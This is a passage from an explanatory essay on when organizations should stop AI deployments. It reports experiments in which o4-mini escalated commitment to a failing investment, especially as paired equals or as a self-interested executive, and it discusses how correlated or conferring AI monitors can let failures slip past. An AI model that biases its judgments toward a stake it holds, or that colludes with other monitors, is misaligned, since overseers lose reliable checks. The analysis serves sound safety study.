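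*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, in several versions of Staw's task. When the model made the investments alone, it moved money away from the failing division, but the later experiments gave very different results.

In one of them, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. They escalated in 99.2 percent of runs when the prompt described them as equals who would decide jointly, but in 46.2 percent when it described one as a vice president and the other as only an adviser. With 500 runs in total, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

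In another experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive, whose stock options depended on the division, also faced a divorce, a child's college fees and the possible loss of their job. On average, the model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget, and it favored the division in 97 percent of 2,000 runs.

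The second result is less alarming than it looks. The executive would profit personally from propping up the division, so the model may have predicted what such a person would do. The prompt also changed many things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. The result for pairs of equals is more relevant, because developers increasingly have several models work together.

The experiment on advice is hard to interpret. A vice president proposed a plan, and the model judged it. After bad news, the model never endorsed putting more money into the failing division, but it endorsed moving the money elsewhere only 13 percent of the time. After good news, it endorsed moving money away from the recovering division 86 percent of the time. Unless the researchers' labels for the plans mean something other than they appear to, the model wasn't reliably following the evidence.

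All these results come from one old, small model, and current models may behave differently. Still, the results suggest some simple precautions. A monitoring model shouldn't have a role with a stake in the project or a record of having approved it. If an organization uses several monitors, each should record its verdict before seeing the others'. If three monitors each miss 20 percent of failures and their errors are independent, less than 1 percent of failures would get past all three. If discussion leads the monitors to agree, or they make the same errors because they are copies of one model, up to 20 percent of failures could get past all three.

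### Pressure from rivals

An AI developer that wants to stop has to consider what its competitors will do. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk, for one, would never join it. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman later responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf notes, but it is much easier to endorse a slowdown than to carry one out. Amodei observes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much of a developer's lead.

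Competition can be a sound reason to continue a deployment. Suppose a chatbot causes 25 serious harms a week and its owner withdraws it. If 80 percent of its use moves to a rival that would cause 20 harms a week at the chatbot's full level of use, the rival will cause another 16, and the withdrawal will prevent only 9. If the rival would cause 35 at that level, it will cause another 28, and the withdrawal will add 3 harms a week.

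This reasoning doesn't involve sunk costs, and a manager who uses it isn't necessarily escalating. But whether it holds depends on how dangerous the rival's product is, which the developer can rarely measure and has an incentive to exaggerate. Someone outside the product team should make that estimate. OpenAI's rule about relaxing its requirements at least requires the company to announce the decision. If every developer adopted a similar rule without strict conditions, the least careful developer could set the standard for all of them.

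Most organizations that use AI face much less of this competitive pressure. A benefits agency has no competitors, and a hospital that turns off a diagnostic tool will not usually lose its patients to another hospital right away.

### When people depend on the system

For these organizations, dependence on the AI is likely to be the bigger obstacle. If a person needs half an hour for each case, the agency's 5,000 weekly cases take 2,500 hours, or more than 60 full-time staff. The agency can switch the service off in a day while it still employs those staff, but if it does so after letting them go, thousands of people will have to wait for their money.

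At that point, keeping a faulty service running might be the right decision, because the value of the alternative, *A* in the formula for when to continue, has fallen sharply. The agency made its mistake earlier, when it gave up that alternative. A limit set at launch will not help if following it has become worse than ignoring it.

The agency should therefore plan its backup when it sets its limit. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering model in about a day because the previous version still worked. The agency could keep an older system ready, or enough trained staff to handle urgent cases, and test the backup by switching the service off for a day each quarter. These drills would cost money and cause some errors, but the agency would learn whether it could still stop using the service before it had to.

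### Stopping part of a system

An organization can sometimes pause a deployment instead of continuing or stopping it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company's classifiers for detecting misuse improve. It affects future models, so existing customers lose nothing they already have. But the condition for ending the pause is vague, because any small improvement could satisfy it. A minimum score on a fixed set of tests would be harder to interpret loosely.

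Suppose 500 complicated cases a week account for 18 of the 25 errors made by the benefits agency's broken service. Staff would need 250 hours a week to handle those cases, which is the work of six or seven people. If they made two harmful errors of their own, the total would fall from 25 to 9, which is slightly better than normal.

Managers who are attached to a system may also use partial stops to avoid a full one. They may remove one feature after another while the central fault remains, and treat each repair as a new reason to wait. The agency can limit this by deciding in advance what would trigger a partial stop and a full one. At 18 errors in a week, it would send the complicated cases to staff and investigate. At 21, it would switch off the whole service, and someone outside the team would have to approve its return. Most false alarms would then lead only to the first step, which takes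 250 hours of staff time a week instead of 2,500.
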